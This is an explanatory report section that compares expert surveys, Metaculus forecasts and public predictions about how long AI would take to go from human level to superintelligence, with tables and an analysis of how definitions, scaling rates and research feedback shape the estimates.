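For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked how likely it was that, once a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within 30 years.

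The last column of the table gives a rough median interval, calculated from the answers on the assumption that the probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic time scale.

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Implied median interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 19 years |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 7 years |
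| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% | 25 years |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | 12 years |

People who attended conferences on general intelligence supplied 42 percent of the replies, so the overall result depends heavily on them. They had chosen to work on the subject and probably thought it more tractable than most of their colleagues did. The most-cited authors gave only a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within 30 years.

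Müller and Bostrom also describe an earlier poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on general intelligence. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2040 for passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and 2045 for Nobel-level research. The dates are five years apart, though the poll did not ask about the interval directly.

The research group AI Impacts has repeated a similar question in larger surveys, but with a much later starting point, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines the end point as machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions, where "vastly better" can mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.

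The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of getting there within two years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median chance for 30 years was 50 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in 2022 and 2023. By the same rough conversion, the later answers imply a median interval of about 19 years. Between 213 and 371 researchers answered the question each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15 percent of the people contacted took part in the 2023 survey.

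In 2022, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023, they moved that date to 2047, but their views of how long it would then take to get from human-level to superhuman AI hardly changed.

The question format may have made the estimated interval longer. When asking about the starting date, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The first group put the date with a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away. AI Impacts asked about the interval only with fixed years, the format that gave the later starting date.

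Respondents also seem unlikely to have taken the words "vastly cheaper" into account. Even if running costs fall only fourfold a year, they fall 16-fold in two years, so a machine that already does every task more cheaply than a person should become vastly cheaper long before 30 years have passed. Yet the median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that it would not do so within that time.

The 2023 respondents greatly overestimated how long AI would take to advance in mathematics. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top journals, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Alpöge, working with Claude, found a computer-checked proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, three years after the survey. Mathematics has unusually clear feedback, so this error does not show that the respondents were equally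 wrong about other fields.

### What researchers think about feedback

AI Impacts also asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2022, 33 percent of respondents thought the argument was likely to be broadly right, 46 percent thought it unlikely, and 21 percent gave it about even odds.

Another question in the same survey gives a rough idea of how much extra research labour would help. The median respondent thought that halving the number of AI researchers over the previous decade would have reduced progress by 25 percent. In the formula for labour and research compute described earlier, this corresponds to an exponent of about 0.42 on labour:

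0.5^0.42 ≈ 0.75

An exponent of 0.42 is between the range of 0.1 to 0.35 in Kwa's note for METR and Greenblatt's 0.55. At 0.42, ten times the labour would make progress about 2.6 times as fast.

METR (2025) reports a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent.

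The two groups' forecasts were closer when they assumed AI systems that outperform human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, with a median of 20.5 percent for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters. METR later estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. That is below the threefold threshold, but there were still more than two years left to reach it.

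Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to autonomous researcher, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies.

Company staff may be better informed because they see unpublished results, but they also chose to work at companies trying to build such systems. The sample can't show which explanation is right, because only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and ten of them came through personal networks or recommendations from other participants.

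### Metaculus

Anyone can submit predictions to the forecasting site Metaculus, which combines them into a community forecast. One question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), is about the time until the first superintelligent AI.

Weak AGI is a fairly low bar. Its conditions include passing a type of Turing test and scoring at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The superintelligent AI must match or surpass the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, or be able to learn the task within a week. The tasks include professional sport, cooking and Nobel-level science, so it needs excellent robots as well as a superhuman mind. It may design separate systems for different tasks.

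| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12.1 to 141.6 months | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8.2 to 120 months | 320 |
| October 2025 | 32.8 months | 9.5 to 135 months | 332 |
| October 2026 | 28.1 months | 8.5 to 117 months | 357 |

The median forecast fell by a third in two years, but the range stayed wide. The October 2026 forecast gave a 25 percent chance of less than nine months and a 25 percent chance of almost ten years or more. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 12 percent chance of more than 50 years.

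An older question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett, 2020), asks about a less demanding end point, a superintelligent "oracle" that only answers questions. The median was 22.4 months in October 2025, about ten months shorter than the median for the superintelligent AI. Forecasters evidently expect AI to take a little longer to do physical work and act independently than to give superhuman answers.

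The community's forecasts do not fit together well. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI in September 2027. Adding 28 months gives January 2030 for the superintelligent AI. But the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030. That system has to meet stricter conditions than weak AGI, but it does not have to match the best humans at everything. Taken literally, the forecasts put superintelligence ten months before general AI.

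Medians do not have to add up exactly, and different people answered each question. About 1,900 forecasters gave a date for general AI, compared with 357 for the interval. Even so, the mismatch suggests that few people have checked one forecast against the other. They also have little reason to, because the interval question can stay open until 2150. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting lacks resolved predictions that would show whose judgement is reliable.

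### What individual researchers and company heads have predicted

Most public predictions by company heads give a date for AGI or for superintelligence, but not the time between them. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, gave both dates in March 2024, when he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025 and smarter than all people combined by 2029. That implies an interval of about four years, to an end point more demanding than DeepMind's, which compares AI with a group of tens of thousands of experts.

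Sam Altman of OpenAI said in December 2024 that there would be a "long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence, but he did not give a number of years. In January 2025 he wrote that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years earlier.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected a short interval. He argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, at least five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. The scaling calculation gives five years for the same gain at tenfold annual growth, so nearly all of the difference comes from feedback.

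The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI for 2029 and a "singularity" for 2045, when people would merge with AI and become vastly more intelligent. These dates are 16 years apart, but AI would probably meet the usual definitions of ASI before the singularity, which goes far beyond them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit of what is possible at some tasks, partly because the outcomes are unpredictable. If many tasks are like this, AI might never meet a definition of superhuman AI that requires it to be far better than people at virtually everything.

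Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the changes will take months or decades. They note that if each gain in ability needs several times as much compute as the last, ability could grow only linearly while effective compute grows exponentially. If ability instead grew in proportion to effective compute, it would also grow exponentially. They consider anything between these cases possible, and feedback from AI research could make growth faster still.

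A researcher who expects AGI late does not necessarily expect a long interval between AGI and superhuman AI. In the podcast, Erdil said AI would take about 30 years to become able to do any job that a person can do remotely. His reason is that some abilities, such as adapting a plan when something goes wrong, seem easy only because evolution has made almost everyone good at them. Models have improved at these much more slowly than at mathematics and programming. If he is right, AI will be far beyond the best humans in many fields by the time it masters the last of these abilities, and it might need little further improvement to count as superhuman.

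### All the estimates in one table

The scaling rows use tenfold growth for the shorter time and fourfold growth for the longer one. "Up to the forecaster" means that forecasters could choose whether to account for feedback from AI research.

| Estimate | Starting point | End point | Includes feedback? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, 1 order of magnitude | Human-level agent | As far above people as people are above chimpanzees | No | 1 to 1.7 years |
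| Scaling, 6 orders of magnitude | Human-level agent | 1,000 times the parameters and training length | No | 6 to 10 years |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Typical human in most professions | Greatly surpasses every human in most professions | Up to the forecaster | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Better and cheaper than workers at every task | Vastly better or cheaper at all professions | Up to the forecaster | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
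| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weak AGI | Matches or surpasses the best humans at every task, including physical ones | Up to the forecaster | Median 28 months |
| Barnett's question, October 2025 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent oracle | Up to the forecaster | Median 22 months |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Yes | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 3 |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Automated Coder | Leads the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional | Yes | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 |
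| AI Futures Project's estimate, used by Gan | Automated Coder | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes | 18 months |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Automated AI researcher | Vastly superhuman | Yes | About a year or less |
| Musk, 2024 | Smarter than any one person | Smarter than all people combined | Not stated | About 4 years |
| Kurzweil | Human level | People merged with far more intelligent AI | Not stated | 16 years |

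### Where the disagreement comes from

Two forecasters who agree about everything except the definitions of human-level and superhuman AI can still give intervals that differ about fivefold. Suppose both accept Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 standard deviations of ability per order of magnitude of effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Going from the best human to three standard deviations above that level would take 2.5 years, while going from the median professional to the AI Futures Project's ASI would take 12.5 years.

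Metaculus forecasters give a median of 28 months, while the 2023 survey implies about 19 years. Definitions can't explain this gap, because the Metaculus question starts from a much weaker AI and ends with one that must match the best humans at everything, so its interval should probably be longer. The Metaculus forecasters answered later, after reasoning models and coding agents had appeared, and they chose to spend time on AI forecasts. The 2023 respondents were researchers whom AI Impacts had contacted because of their publications.

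The time estimate depends about as much on how much ability each order of magnitude of scaling adds as on the definitions used. The highest estimate from brain size is six standard deviations per order of magnitude. At that rate, going from the best human to three standard deviations above takes half an order of magnitude, or six months if scale grows tenfold a year. Some of the language-model comparisons give only one standard deviation per order of magnitude, so the same gap takes three orders of magnitude, or three years.

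Feedback matters most when the gap is large. A constant speed-up, such as a doubling of the pace, shortens every interval in the same proportion. But if each gain in ability also makes the next one faster, the later orders of magnitude take much less time than the first. In this example, the first order always takes a year:

| Time for each further order of magnitude | 1 order | 3 orders | 6 orders |
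|---|---|---|---|
| 20% longer than the last | 1 year | 3.6 years | 9.9 years |
| Same as the last | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
| 20% shorter than the last | 1 year | 2.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Half as long as the last | 1 year | 1.8 years | 2 years |

With strong feedback, a gap of six orders of magnitude takes only twice as long to close as a gap of one. A forecaster who expects such feedback can therefore be fairly confident that the interval will be short, even if they are very unsure about the gap. Without feedback, or if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the agents improve, the same uncertainty about the gap means that the interval could be one year or ten.
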